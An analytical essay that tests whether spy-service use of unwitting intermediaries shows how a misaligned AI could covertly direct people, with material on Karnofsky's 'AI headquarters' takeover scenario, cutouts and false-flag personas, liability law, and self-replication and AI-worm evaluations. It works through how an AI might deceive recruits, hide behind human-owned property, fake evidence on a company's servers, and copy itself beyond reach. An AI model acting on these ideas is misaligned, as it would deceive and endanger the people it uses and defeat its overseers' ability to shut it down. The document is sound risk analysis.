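# Where spy-service practice fails as a model for an AI directing people who do not know it

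## The comparison and how to test it

Intelligence services have long used people who did not know whom they were working for, and they call such people "unwitting". Since at least 2008, writers on AI risk have raised the possibility that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could similarly get people to run errands, sign leases or buy equipment without telling them what the work was for. The spy services' record is a natural place to look for evidence that this could work.

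The argument from that record is short.

1. Intelligence services have used unwitting people, some of them for years.
2. An AI can write messages and make payments.
3. Therefore an AI could direct unwitting people for a long time.

The second line is hardly in doubt today, but the conclusion follows only if messages and money were what made the arrangement work for the services. A state service also had other supports. It could post officers abroad as diplomats, whom the host country could not prosecute, and its own courts left them alone. It had home territory to retreat to, ways of getting endangered people out, and often an employee living close to the people it used. If unwitting people stayed useful because of these supports, the record is evidence against the argument, but if the supports mostly served somebody else, the record may apply quite well to an AI.

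### How AI-risk writers have put it

The main text is a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He later joined the AI company Anthropic, where, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he works on its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the essay, Karnofsky asked whether AI systems could overpower humanity, setting aside whether they would want to. He supposed systems with roughly human abilities rather than superhuman intelligence, and estimated that there could be several hundred million copies running for about a year.

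One common objection is that software has no body. Karnofsky replied, in part, that AIs could recruit humans. The methods he listed were "manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats", plus sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The recruits might rent servers and buy property in their own names for what he called an "AI headquarters". AIs might also use threats to recruit political leaders or the heads of AI companies. He also imagined AIs renting computing power by posing as ordinary customers, and "unwitting, or allied" humans helping to build robots with hidden back doors. He offered all of these as speculative examples.

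Most of that list is not about unwitting people. Someone who accepts the promise knows that an AI is making it and roughly what the AI wants. A blackmail victim knows from the first message that something is badly wrong, though perhaps not who is behind it. Only deception, and some kinds of manipulation, would produce a helper who believes the job is ordinary. Karnofsky's historical parallel is with civil wars and revolutions, whose participants generally know which side they are on. Refuting the spy comparison therefore does not answer him, because his argument can rest on willing allies instead. His list, even if plausible, also gives no evidence about how long a deceived person stays deceived.

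The recruitment step depends less on huge numbers of AIs than it might seem. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, questioned whether people could manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers arriving within about a year, or find broad uses for them. The writer, a self-described non-specialist, still thought the takeover conclusion plausible without such numbers. Karnofsky also allowed for a variant in which a single AI makes a few copies of itself and recruits a few human allies.

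An older scenario is closer to the spy comparison. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a very fast AI that needs a human to do one piece of laboratory work. It would look online for at least one person "who can be paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story". He called the scenario "strictly something I am thinking of". A few pages earlier, he had warned that every added detail makes a story less probable, though readers often judge it more probable.

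The person in this scenario has to stay fooled for only a single errand, within a plan that takes about a week. That is a far weaker claim than the conclusion of the argument above, so it is easier to believe. An AI that needs only one person to accept can approach thousands of strangers and ignore the refusals. But if it needs the same people again next year, each person it adds increases the risk that someone will work out what is going on.

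### The terms, with one invented case

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from words that don't make clear who knew what. The CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* defines an officer as an employee of the agency, and an agent as typically a foreign citizen who spies on their own country for the United States. Such an agent usually knows they are spying. A delivery driver who unknowingly carries a spy's parcel is not an agent in this sense, but the word "intermediary" covers both.

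The examples use an invented case. Ilse answers an advertisement from Harbour Documents, a firm that exists only on paper. Every week she collects a sealed envelope from a locker and takes it to an office in another city, and the firm pays her by bank transfer. The envelopes hold papers that a clerk has copied at a ministry. The clerk knows he is spying. A bookkeeper runs the firm for a foreign intelligence service.

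| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Whoever sets the tasks and whose purpose they serve, whether a state service or an AI | The foreign service decides which papers it wants. |
| Intermediary | A person who carries out a task for a principal, directly or through others | Ilse carries the envelopes. |
| Unwitting | Not knowing at least one of three things: the purpose of the task, who the principal is, or that the principal is a machine | Ilse thinks the envelopes hold contracts. |
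| Cutout | A person or body that stands between principal and intermediary so that neither can identify the other | Ilse and the service each deal only with the bookkeeper's firm, and neither could name the other. |
| Handler | The person who recruits, instructs, pays and watches over an agent; a case officer is a handler on a service's staff | An officer meets the clerk every month, pays him and listens to his worries. |
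| False flag | Recruiting or tasking someone in the name of an employer or cause that is not the real one | The bookkeeper hires Ilse in the name of a commercial firm. |
| Compartmentalization | Giving each person only the information that their own task needs | Ilse knows a locker and an address, and has never heard of the clerk. |
| Diplomatic cover | Posting an intelligence officer abroad as an accredited diplomat, who is immune from prosecution there | The clerk's handler works at the embassy as a second secretary. |
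| Exfiltration | Secretly bringing an endangered agent or officer out of a hostile country | When the police close in, the service smuggles the clerk across the border. |
| Low-level agent | An untrained person who does simple tasks for pay, often after an approach online; the press often says "disposable agent" | A teenager photographs the ministry's car park for cash. |
| Persona | An invented identity under which a principal deals with an intermediary | Ilse's instructions come from a "Mr Brandt", who does not exist. |
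| Awareness | The point at which an intermediary realises that the task or the employer is not what the principal claimed | An envelope splits and Ilse sees a ministry stamp. |
| Exposure | The point at which investigators identify the principal; it may come long after awareness, or never | Two years later the police trace the firm's money to the service. |

Cutouts look like the part of spy-service practice that an AI could most easily copy. *The Kremlin's Criminal Army*, a newsletter article, describes Cold War cutouts as trusted go-betweens who carried money and messages, so that investigators who broke an operation found the go-between and missed the government. The word "trusted" suggests that many of them knew a fair amount, as Ilse's bookkeeper does. Using a cutout can therefore require finding one more person who knows, even though the AI's scheme depends on nobody knowing.

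Real intermediaries can be ordinary people. *The Cyberespionage Gig Economy* (Uren, 2025) describes the arrest of two Dutch teenagers whom pro-Russian hackers had reportedly recruited on Telegram. The Dutch authorities allege that their task was to collect Wi-Fi data along a route in The Hague. According to a comment in RUSI's *‘Disposable’ operatives for hire are a new menace for western countries* (2026), whoever runs such recruits need not even be in the same time zone.

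### Three things an intermediary may not know

Official definitions of "unwitting" differ on what the person does not know. Reagan's *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a glossary edited by a retired US Army colonel, lists three. In two of them, an unwitting person does not know that the US government is behind the arrangement. The third also covers someone "unaware of the true nature of the activities". Definitions of "witting" differ too. The joint military definition requires a person to know both a fact and its connection to intelligence work. An Air Force manual requires only knowledge of "certain aspects" of a clandestine organization, so a person can be witting by that standard and still be ignorant of a great deal.

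It is cleaner to ask about each piece of knowledge separately, and with an AI as principal there are three.

The purpose of the task is the piece people most often have in mind. Reagan's example is unsolicited correspondence, such as a request for a research paper or an invitation to take part in a survey, which may actually be used to identify people for a foreign service to target later. A scientist who replies understands the questions but doesn't know what the answers are for. The purpose can be hidden even when the employer is known, as when a clerk knows that a ministry pays him but never learns what his reports are for.

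A person can know that a job is illegal without knowing who ordered it. Suppose Ilse's envelopes rattled and she wrongly concluded long ago that she was carrying drugs. That belief might make her harder to alarm, because she would expect smugglers to use false names and odd pick-up points. She would also have her own reason to avoid the police. An honest courier who noticed something strange would have neither a ready explanation nor that reason to keep quiet. Evidence about how long knowing criminals worked for an unknown principal is therefore weak evidence about people who believed their job was legitimate.

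The new item is that the principal is a machine. The Cold War record has no bearing on this, because every handler in it was human. It is also unclear how much people would care if they found out. A freelancer who would drop a client for being a foreign intelligence service might not mind that it was an AI, particularly if the work seemed harmless and the money arrived, while someone else might immediately contact a journalist.

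A statement such as "she worked for them for five years without knowing" is incomplete unless it includes what she did not know. An assessor who collects such cases should sort them by what the person did not know before comparing how long they lasted.

### Four questions to ask of each support

The same care applies to the supports that spy services had: diplomatic immunity, safe territory, escape routes and handlers. These helped different people in different ways, so an AI that lacks one may be at a large disadvantage or none at all. Four questions help to tell which.

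1. Whom did it protect: the officer, the agent or the operation?
2. Did it matter for unwitting people, or only for those who knew?
3. Can an AI replace it?
4. What happened when a service lost it?

The first question matters because an AI has no officer for the police to arrest. It therefore loses little by lacking a support that only kept officers out of prison, though somebody can seize its servers and accounts. The second question removes supports that existed to serve people with a secret to keep. In the third, "replace" should include cases where the AI does not need the support at all. The fourth is the closest the record comes to an experiment, since services have sometimes lost a support and had to carry on without it. The experiment is rough because a service that lost one support usually kept the others, whereas an AI might start with none.

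The embassy officer's diplomatic cover protects him but not Ilse, who would have to answer for herself if the police stopped her with an envelope. Her ignorance does not depend on his cover either, because she has never met him. It affects her job only indirectly, since the clerk might lose his nerve if the officer went to prison, and the envelopes would then stop. An AI cannot be accredited as a diplomat, but it has no body to imprison. On the first three questions, then, the lack of diplomatic cover seems to matter little for an AI that needs only somebody like Ilse, and more for one that needs somebody like the clerk.

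Suppose Ilse writes to Mr Brandt that a guard at the station asked what she was carrying. Somebody has to notice that she is frightened and calm her down, or decide to stop using her. That attention protects the operation, and it matters at least as much for an unwitting courier as for a knowing spy, who expects trouble and has already thought about it. It is an open question whether a reassuring email could replace a meeting in person. The comparison gives different results for the two supports, even though the same officer provides both, so they should be considered separately.

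To answer the fourth question, an assessor needs real rather than invented cases of spy services that lost their embassies, their safe ground or their people on the spot.

### Why the famous spies are poor evidence

Most of the spies people can name knew whom they were working for. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, draws on Robert Hanssen of the FBI, Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Kim Philby of Britain's MI6, who all knew they were working for Moscow. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) includes Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, who knew she was working for Havana. These examples suit the two works, which address an AI system inside an institution that trusts it. The AI there is in Hanssen's position, and its employer is unaware, whereas the argument about unwitting intermediaries puts the AI in Moscow's position,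 directing people who do not know whom they are working for.

The easiest mistake here is to use the length of one of these careers to estimate how long an arrangement like Ilse's would go undetected. Hanssen spied for more than two decades, and the FBI caught him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source, but he was a trained man who knew he had a secret to keep. No one has given Ilse a reason for secrecy, so she will mention the locker to her sister, complain about Mr Brandt to a friend, and perhaps ask at the delivery office what the envelopes are for. She also has no guilty habits for anyone to notice, whereas Ames lived far beyond his visible means. The first difference makes early detection more likely and the second makes it less likely, and an assessor cannot tell from the careers of Hanssen or Ames which effect is larger.

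## Diplomatic cover and legal impunity

A spy who works at an embassy as a second secretary has the same legal protection as a real second secretary. It comes from the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a 1961 treaty that almost every state has joined. Article 29 bars the host country from arresting or detaining a diplomat, and article 31 gives the diplomat immunity from its criminal courts. If the host's counterintelligence officers catch the second secretary meeting a source, the host can declare him *persona non grata* (unwelcome) under article 9 without giving a reason. His government must then recall him or end his posting. The host can do nothing more to him unless his government waives his immunity, which it has little reason to do if it sent him to spy.

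The treaty also protects the embassy where the officer works. Host officials may not enter it without permission, seize its archives or open the diplomatic bag, so his notes on his agents are safe too.

Host countries put up with this because they have diplomats of their own abroad. If they jail a foreign diplomat, they can expect another government to jail one of theirs. Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, an introduction written for the United Nations, attributed the treaty's success partly to "the effectiveness of reciprocity as a sanction".

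Hall (2025) noted in *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation*, a review for the UK Parliament, that a diplomat has diplomatic immunity only in the country that accredited him. Intelligence officers in Britain without accreditation have no such immunity, and the UK openly aims to prosecute them. Hall's example of a violent diplomat is Assadollah Assadi, from the failed Iranian plot to bomb a gathering near Paris in 2018. He was accredited in Austria but arrested in Germany. A Belgian court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2021, and Iran got him back two years later in exchange for a Belgian aid worker.

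### Refusal to extradite and prisoner exchange

As Assadi's release suggests, a state can still help an officer whose cover has failed or who never had any, most simply by refusing to extradite him once he is home. In 2007 Britain asked Russia to extradite Andrei Lugovoi, whom prosecutors wanted to try for the murder of Alexander Litvinenko in London. Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, refused, and Lugovoi won a seat in its parliament the same year.

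A state's refusal to extradite an officer protects him only if he gets home, and Vadim Krasikov did not. In August 2019 he shot Zelimkhan Khangoshvili, a Georgian citizen who had fought Russian troops in Chechnya, in a park in central Berlin. Witnesses saw the gunman throw a bicycle, a gun and a wig into the river Spree, according to ABC News' *Putin called him a patriot. But who is Vadim Krasikov*. The police arrested him, and a German court sentenced him to life in prison.

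In 2022 Russia offered to free American prisoners in return for Krasikov, but US officials did not take the offer seriously because Germany was holding him. Swissinfo reported that President Biden raised the matter with the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, in January 2024, and that Scholz agreed to release Krasikov as a favour to Biden. According to DW's *Why Germany was key to prisoner swap deal with Russia* (2024), Moscow released 16 prisoners on 1 August in exchange for eight Russians held in the West. Krasikov was among the eight, and Putin embraced him when he stepped off the plane.

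The prospect of a prisoner exchange protected Krasikov much less than diplomatic immunity would have. He spent almost five years in custody, and Russia could free him only because it held people whom other governments badly wanted back. Russia also had a particular reason to try. According to the Kremlin's spokesman, speaking after the exchange, Krasikov had served with some of the president's bodyguards (DW, 2024). His return showed other officers that the state would try to bring them home. It is hard to imagine Moscow making the same effort for Ilse, who doesn't know that she works for it and whose imprisonment would not discourage its officers.

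### What an AI has in place of immunity

Diplomatic immunity stops a host country from acting against an intelligence officer even when the country knows exactly who he is and what he did. An AI has no body to imprison, but this does not give it equivalent protection, because no comparable rule restrains anyone who identifies it. The developer can switch it off, a platform can close its accounts, and a bank can freeze the money it uses. None of them needs to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt first, and most could act on suspicion alone.

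In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a paper mainly on English criminal law, Krook (2026) argued that punishing an AI would be impractical. If a court banned one instance (a single running copy), the user could open a new chat or a new account and carry on. A penalty against the whole model would also punish instances that had done nothing wrong. An AI might copy itself elsewhere before either penalty took effect. Krook also considered a proposal to group all of one user's AI agents into an "Algorithmic Corporation", which a court could fine until it went bankrupt, but thought the idea still had problems.

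These are good objections to punishment as a deterrent, but weaker reasons to think an AI is safe from investigators, who can stop an operation even if the AI feels no guilt or fear. Suppose an AI rather than a foreign service runs Harbour Documents, the paper firm that employs Ilse. Police who trace her wages reach a bank, then perhaps a company that rents out servers. Both will normally comply with a court order. Krook noted that chat logs can serve as evidence and that a US court has ordered an AI company to preserve them. If an embassy officer ran the firm, the trail might end at the embassy, which the police could not enter.

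An AI also has no government to retaliate or bargain on its behalf. Its developer might fight a court order to protect a product or its customers' privacy. But if the AI is misaligned, the developer is also a victim of the deception, and probably the party best placed to shut the system down. A state using an AI as its own tool could protect the people and equipment behind it, but that would be ordinary espionage.

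Before exposure, an AI may well be safer than an officer under cover, because no surveillance team can follow it from an embassy to a meeting and it has no suspicious job title. After exposure it is much worse off, at least when it runs on machines that investigators or a cooperative company can reach. The officer flies home with everything he knows and his service can send a successor, while the AI may lose its money, accounts and records and be deleted, all on the same afternoon. Copies beyond anyone's reach would change that, but the AI would then be protected by their location rather than by law.

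Ilse's ignorance never depended on the officer's cover, so an assessor should treat the lack of cover as mainly reducing an operation's chances of surviving exposure, and hardly reducing how long people like Ilse remain unaware. The large expulsions of Russian officers from Europe since 2022 are a test of what a service does without cover, though they also removed its handlers.

### The person who does the work

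Hall pointed out that a diplomat's immunity is personal and does not absolve anyone who acted with him, so the intermediary can be the only person the police are able to arrest. After the killing of Kim Jong-nam, for example, North Korean suspects flew home, and two women who said they thought they were filming a prank stood trial.

In English law, an innocent agent is someone who does not know that another person is using them to commit a crime. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, whom Krook quotes, wrote that the law treats the innocent agent "as a puppet". The person who uses the agent counts as the one who committed the crime, not merely as an accomplice.

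Krook illustrates this with *Saunders & Archer*, a sixteenth-century case. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. His wife was innocent because she did not know about the poison. The case is a slightly awkward example because Saunders had not planned for her to pass the apple on, whereas a principal who sends Ilse to a locker every week uses her deliberately.

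Ilse's protection depends on what she knows. Krook warned that a "don't ask questions" approach might count as wilful ignorance, which a court can treat as knowledge. A wrong guess may not protect her either. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld a man's conviction for attempting to deal in illegal drugs, although the powder he handled turned out to be harmless. If Ilse had believed that her envelopes held drugs, she could be guilty of a crime even without knowing about the stolen papers.

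The doctrine of innocent agency works well enough when a human directs the innocent agent, because the law assigns the guilt to whoever gave the orders. When an AI gave the orders, there is no one to assign the guilt to, because the law currently treats an AI as software or property, which cannot have a guilty mind.

### Krook's scenarios and the responsibility gap

Krook applied this to AI agents that hire people through freelance platforms. He calls these people "taskers", and they are intermediaries in the sense used here. He sets out three scenarios in his introduction.

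- A user gives an AI agent a legal goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it. In Krook's example, the user asks it to "make me lots of money" and returns to find a pyramid scheme, with a registered company and weekly meetings that hired people organised. The user never intended a crime, and the developer did not foresee one.
- Nobody can identify the user, who may have hidden behind a shell company or an anonymous connection. Investigators cannot tell whether the agent followed instructions or departed from them. The tasker may be the only human they can find, and Krook thought this could give law enforcement a strong incentive to hold the tasker responsible.
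- A user sets up a team of AI agents, which give instructions to other agents, which in turn hire taskers. Each branch may know only its own part, as in a terrorist organisation divided into cells. The user's original instruction may be so remote from the crime that nobody can show intent.

The body of the paper also covers cases where a user deliberately gets an AI to commit a crime and where a group of users acts together. In every case, the tasker's liability depends on what they knew.

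The result is what Krook calls a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. A crime has occurred, but the law can hold nobody responsible. Krook counted 20 outcomes, one for each of four parties in five scenarios. The party was clearly liable in one outcome, possibly liable in ten, and not liable in nine. This count overstates the gap because the AI itself is one of the four parties and is never liable. It accounts for five of the nine, including one in a scenario where the human user is plainly guilty. But the gap is real in the case of most interest here, where a misaligned AI acts on its own and everyone it hires is ignorant.

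To close this gap, Krook proposed holding users and taskers strictly liable for "common knowledge risks", which means a court could convict them without proof that they knew or intended anything. A tasker who did a job for an AI agent could then be guilty because the danger of such jobs was widely known, even if that job looked harmless.

The paper gives little support for extending this to taskers. Its section on them keeps the existing rule, from *Johnson v Youden*, that an accomplice must know the essential facts of the offence. It then suggests that courts may develop a duty to take reasonable care, so that someone who accepted a huge payment from an AI agent without checking would be negligent. Negligence is a much milder standard, because a careful person can meet it.

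In Krook's own example, an AI splits a planned attack into errands for different people, including hiring storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal and looks ordinary, so the person who buys the tickets could not discover the plan by being more careful. Strict liability would punish that person even though they could have avoided the offence only by refusing all such work.

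Hall raised a related worry about the milder test in UK national security law, under which people can be guilty of some offences because of what they "ought reasonably to know". In one of his examples, a person finds a flat for an embassy official without realising that ordinary diplomats have other ways to get housing, and that the flat will be a safe house. Defenders of strict standards often point to drivers and gun owners, but Hall argued that someone drawn into an apparently innocent favour is in a different position from someone who chooses to drive on a public road. The objection applies with more force to strict liability, under which it would not matter what a reasonable person would have noticed.

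The best argument for holding taskers strictly liable is that strict liability encourages vigilance, as it does for factories that handle dangerous chemicals. Krook applies that comparison to AI developers, and it fits them better because they can test and change their products, whereas a tasker sees only one errand.

### The foreign power condition without a foreign power

The UK's *National Security Act 2023* turns some conduct that would otherwise be minor, or even legal, into a serious crime if it meets the "foreign power condition". The condition is part of all but four of the Act's new offences, according to Hall. Conduct can meet it in either of two ways:

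1. The person acts for or on behalf of a foreign power, and knows this or ought reasonably to know it, given the other things they know.
2. The person intends to benefit a foreign power. The foreign power need not be aware of it, and prosecutors need not show which one the person had in mind.

Section 32 defines a foreign power as a foreign head of state, government, government agency, local authority or governing party. Parliament deliberately left out state-owned companies. An AI that acts for itself is none of these, so nobody can meet the foreign power condition by working on its behalf, however suspicious the work looks. If a government were directing the AI, the condition could apply, because the Act covers indirect relationships.

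Suppose Mr Brandt tells Ilse that he works for Russian intelligence, and she keeps carrying the envelopes because she wants to help Russia. Her intention appears to meet the condition even if Brandt is an AI persona with no connection to Russia. Hall explained that the intention part of the condition helps prosecutors deal with false flags. No court seems to have considered a false flag with no state behind it, but the wording does not require a state to be involved.

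The closest real case is that of Howard Phillips, a 65-year-old from Essex who offered his services to two men he took for Russian agents. They were undercover British officers (Blackburn, 2025). Phillips suggested they say "mother" instead of "Moscow", according to the Crown Prosecution Service, and told them he had applied for a job at the UK Border Force. A jury convicted him in July 2025 of assisting a foreign intelligence service, and a judge later sentenced him to seven years in prison. That offence has no foreign power condition, so the case is not a precedent for how courts would interpret the condition. It does show that a person who means to help a foreign state can commit a serious state-threat offence even when no foreign state gave the orders.

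The law therefore treats two kinds of deceived people very differently. If Ilse believes her contracts are genuine, she does not meet the condition when an AI is giving the orders. She might meet it if a foreign service were giving them, because a jury could decide that she ought to have known. If she believes she is a Russian spy, she probably meets the condition in either case. Ordinary offences such as theft or arson apply whoever set the task.

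In July 2026, Parliament passed the National Security (State Threats) Act, which lets the Home Secretary designate groups that carry out hostile activity linked to foreign states. The first three were Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, a group it allegedly directed, and a volunteer corps under Russian military intelligence. The Home Office's *Support for IRGC outlawed in crackdown on foreign state proxies* (2026) announced that prosecutors would no longer have to establish a link to a foreign power in every case.

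To fall under this law, people who work for an AI would still need a connection to a designated body. The committee version of UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* described a body as including "any association or combination of persons", which does not easily fit an AI acting alone. The Home Office's official factsheet, *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026), gives a hypothetical case in which a stranger online offers somebody £1,000 to set fire to a media company's offices, without explaining why. The recipient breaks the new law, and is not just an arsonist for hire, because he has other information that the money comes from a designated body.

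### Whether fear of the law makes people suspicious

The UK government evidently hopes that it will. In *A guide to the National Security Act 2023 for security professionals*, it warns private security workers that they may be at risk of committing an offence, and advises them to find out who a client is and whether the client is part of a foreign power. Hall expected the authorities to use successful prosecutions as public lessons, and after the Phillips verdict a senior prosecutor described the conviction as a "clear message" to anyone considering helping Russia. These statements are evidence of what officials intend, not of whether anyone has become harder to deceive.

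Some people have probably read the guide. A private investigator who has read it and has a business to lose may refuse a client who won't give a verifiable name. That would be a problem for an AI with a thin persona, even though the guide isn't about AI. A teenager who takes cash jobs from strangers on Telegram is unlikely to have read it. Ilse is harder to predict, because she thinks she is carrying contracts and has no reason to look up espionage law.

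Fear of prosecution may also discourage people from reporting what they discover. Once Ilse sees the ministry stamp in the torn envelope, carrying on would make her guilty or close to it. Going to the police would mean admitting to months of deliveries and hoping a prosecutor agrees she could not have known. The less protection the law gives for past ignorance, the more attractive it becomes to resign and say nothing. Strict liability would make this worse, since her ignorance would be no defence. Tougher liability could therefore lead people to realise sooner what they are involved in but delay its exposure, and nobody appears to have measured either effect.

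Court verdicts are unreliable evidence of how long people stay unaware, because a person can be both legally guilty and unwitting. A man who sets fire to a warehouse for an anonymous client is guilty of arson but may not know who the client is. Under a test of what someone ought to have known, a court can convict a courier who didn't actually know. An assessor who counted the convicted as witting and the acquitted as unwitting would misclassify both people.

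## Safe havens and exfiltration

When police break up a spy service's operation abroad, most of what the service needs to start another is safe at home. Its files are in a building that foreign police cannot search, its money comes from a national budget, and the people who trained the last officers can train the next ones. The service also has time, because it can stop contacting everyone it uses in a country for two years and still pay its staff.

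*The Spy and the Traitor* (Foy, 2019), a review of Ben Macintyre's book of that name, recounted how Britain and the Soviet Union each expelled 31 suspected intelligence officers in 1985 over the escape of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB colonel who had spied for Britain. The KGB lost many of its people in London, but Aldrich Ames's handlers were elsewhere and his file was in Moscow. Ames, who had started selling CIA secrets to the KGB that April, went on spying for it until his arrest in 1994.

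Services very rarely lose their home territory, but East Germany's foreign intelligence service did when the state collapsed in 1990. Its records, which had been safe while the state existed, became evidence against the people named in them. The CIA obtained a copy of the service's card index, which helped German investigators find Rainer Rupp, who had spied for East Germany inside NATO's headquarters.

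### Gordievsky's escape from Moscow

Britain's MI6 recruited Gordievsky in the 1970s, while he worked at the Soviet embassy in Copenhagen. When he began handing over KGB documents, he asked for an exfiltration plan. MI6 decided to drive him across the Finnish border and called the plan PIMLICO. According to Foy, several officers regularly practised every detail of it.

In spring 1985 Gordievsky was in London, about to become head of the KGB's station there, when Moscow abruptly summoned him home. The Daily Beast's *How the KGB Closed In On Its Most Notorious Double Agent* describes a hurried meeting in a safe house, where his handlers offered to let him defect and stay in Britain with his family. He thought hard about it and decided to go back. The handlers then went through his escape plan with him again, which was by then seven years old.

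In Moscow the KGB gave Gordievsky drugged brandy and interrogated him, then sent him to a sanatorium to rest while it kept him under surveillance. Ames named him to the KGB in June. Spyscape's *Escape or Die* quotes Gordievsky as saying he would die unless he got out of the country within a few weeks.

Oleg Gordievsky signalled to MI6 by standing outside a Moscow bakery with a Safeway carrier bag. A man walked past eating a Mars bar and carrying a Harrods bag to show that MI6 had received the message. Gordievsky then had to lose the officers watching his flat and travel about 500 miles to a meeting point by train and by hitchhiking. According to the Stratford Herald's *Oleg Gordievsky the spy who helped avert a nuclear war*, MI6's Moscow station chief and his deputy prepared to drive the same way with their wives and the station chief's 15-month-old daughter. Their pretext was that the deputy's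 wife needed medical treatment in Finland. Gordievsky crossed the border in the boot of a car, in his underwear, under a heat-shielding blanket meant to hide him from the guards' dogs.

MI6 bought him a house in Britain, where he lived under an assumed name. He had left his wife and two daughters behind because she had called the idea of fleeing idiotic when he sounded her out. Moscow did not let them leave until 1991.

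The plan probably influenced him most in London, before anyone used it. He could have stayed there safely, but he left after MI6 reassured him that PIMLICO was ready. It is hard to say how much the reassurance mattered, because he had never seriously considered MI6's earlier offers to let him defect. But an agent with no way out would have had a much stronger reason to stay. The plan may therefore have helped persuade him to go into the danger it later got him out of. Part of its value to MI6 was that it kept an agent working who might otherwise have stopped.

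His case is famous partly because the plan worked. The Soviet authorities executed at least ten of the agents whom Ames betrayed.

### People who do not know they need rescuing

Gordievsky asked for an escape plan because he knew what the KGB did to traitors. Ilse believes that she carries contracts, so she would never think to ask Harbour Documents how it would get her out of the country. If Mr Brandt offered her an escape plan, she would wonder why a courier needed one. Offering a plan to someone like her would be counterproductive, so an AI that cannot provide one is at no disadvantage while she remains unaware.

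The clerk at the ministry would want to know what happens if the police come for him, and an AI with no officers, cars or country could offer him little. An AI that relied on the willing allies in Karnofsky's essay would have the same problem, because a promise of good treatment once AIs are in charge would be little help to someone who expects to be arrested next week.

With Ilse, the problem comes when the envelope splits and she sees the ministry stamp. She then has something to fear, and the police can offer her protection from whoever she has been working for, and perhaps leniency, while Mr Brandt can offer more money, another story or a threat. Fear of prosecution may still keep her quiet, but if an AI uses many people like her, the chance that at least one of them reports it grows quickly, even if each is unlikely to.

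A state could in principle offer Ilse a flat in a country that would refuse to extradite her, but probably no service would do this for a courier. MI6 spent years preparing to rescue the KGB colonel Oleg Gordievsky, and the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had to approve the operation personally. The service would more likely stop answering Ilse's emails. An AI is therefore at less of a disadvantage when she finds out who is directing her than Gordievsky's story suggests. The larger difference comes afterwards, when she goes to the police, because the service still has its home territory and an AI has none.

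### Karnofsky's "AI headquarters"

The closest thing an AI could have to home territory is a set of computers it could keep using after people start looking for it. It would need the hardware, someone to host it, and a way to pay.

In an appendix to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky wrote that if it became obvious that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore want one or more "headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers, do research and build equipment. Human allies might rent or buy it with money they had made by following the AIs' instructions. Since the property would officially belong to people, he thought the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger.

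He also described a version in which the AIs need no new property. AIs already running on a company's servers might find security holes and use them to fake the evidence of what they were doing. The company would think they were working for it while they used its servers as their base.

The AIs at a headquarters could then earn money, buy more computing power and perhaps spread across several sites. Eventually they might have enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack them, as governments hesitate to attack many small countries today.

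An AI's headquarters would resemble a spy service's home territory only once it could deter an attack. Everyone knows where the Russian services have their offices, but the police in Berlin can't act on that knowledge. Until the AI's headquarters could deter an attack, it would be safe only while nobody realised what it was, because a court could issue a warrant for it like any other building.

The headquarters would also depend on the people whose names were on the lease. If they were willing allies, any of them could confess. If they believed they were renting space for a trading firm, they would have to keep believing it through electricity bills, repairs and tax returns for as long as the headquarters existed.

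### Tests of self-copying

Researchers have measured parts of this since at least 2023. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, covers four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copying the model onto new machines, and keeping it running there. The models of the time could rent machines from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass identity checks or set up deployments that lasted.

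Later that year, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of these evaluations. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at the later steps of copying themselves and keeping their access. The tasks were simplified, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

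In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model on it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6%. Both copied an open-weight model, which anyone can download, rather than themselves, because Anthropic does not release their weights. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open-weight model, copied itself in 33% of its runs.

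The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single prompt. With no further human help, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, taking 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had rented all the machines and given each target one easy weakness and no defences. They stopped the experiment after the third copy, so it does not show how long the copies would have lasted.

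Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a program that needed no rented computing power. It ran its AI model on the machines it had taken over, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing and no AI company could cut it off. In 15 seven-day experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of about 20. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this network was deliberately vulnerable, and that ordinary measures such as patching and disconnecting infected machines still stop the spread.

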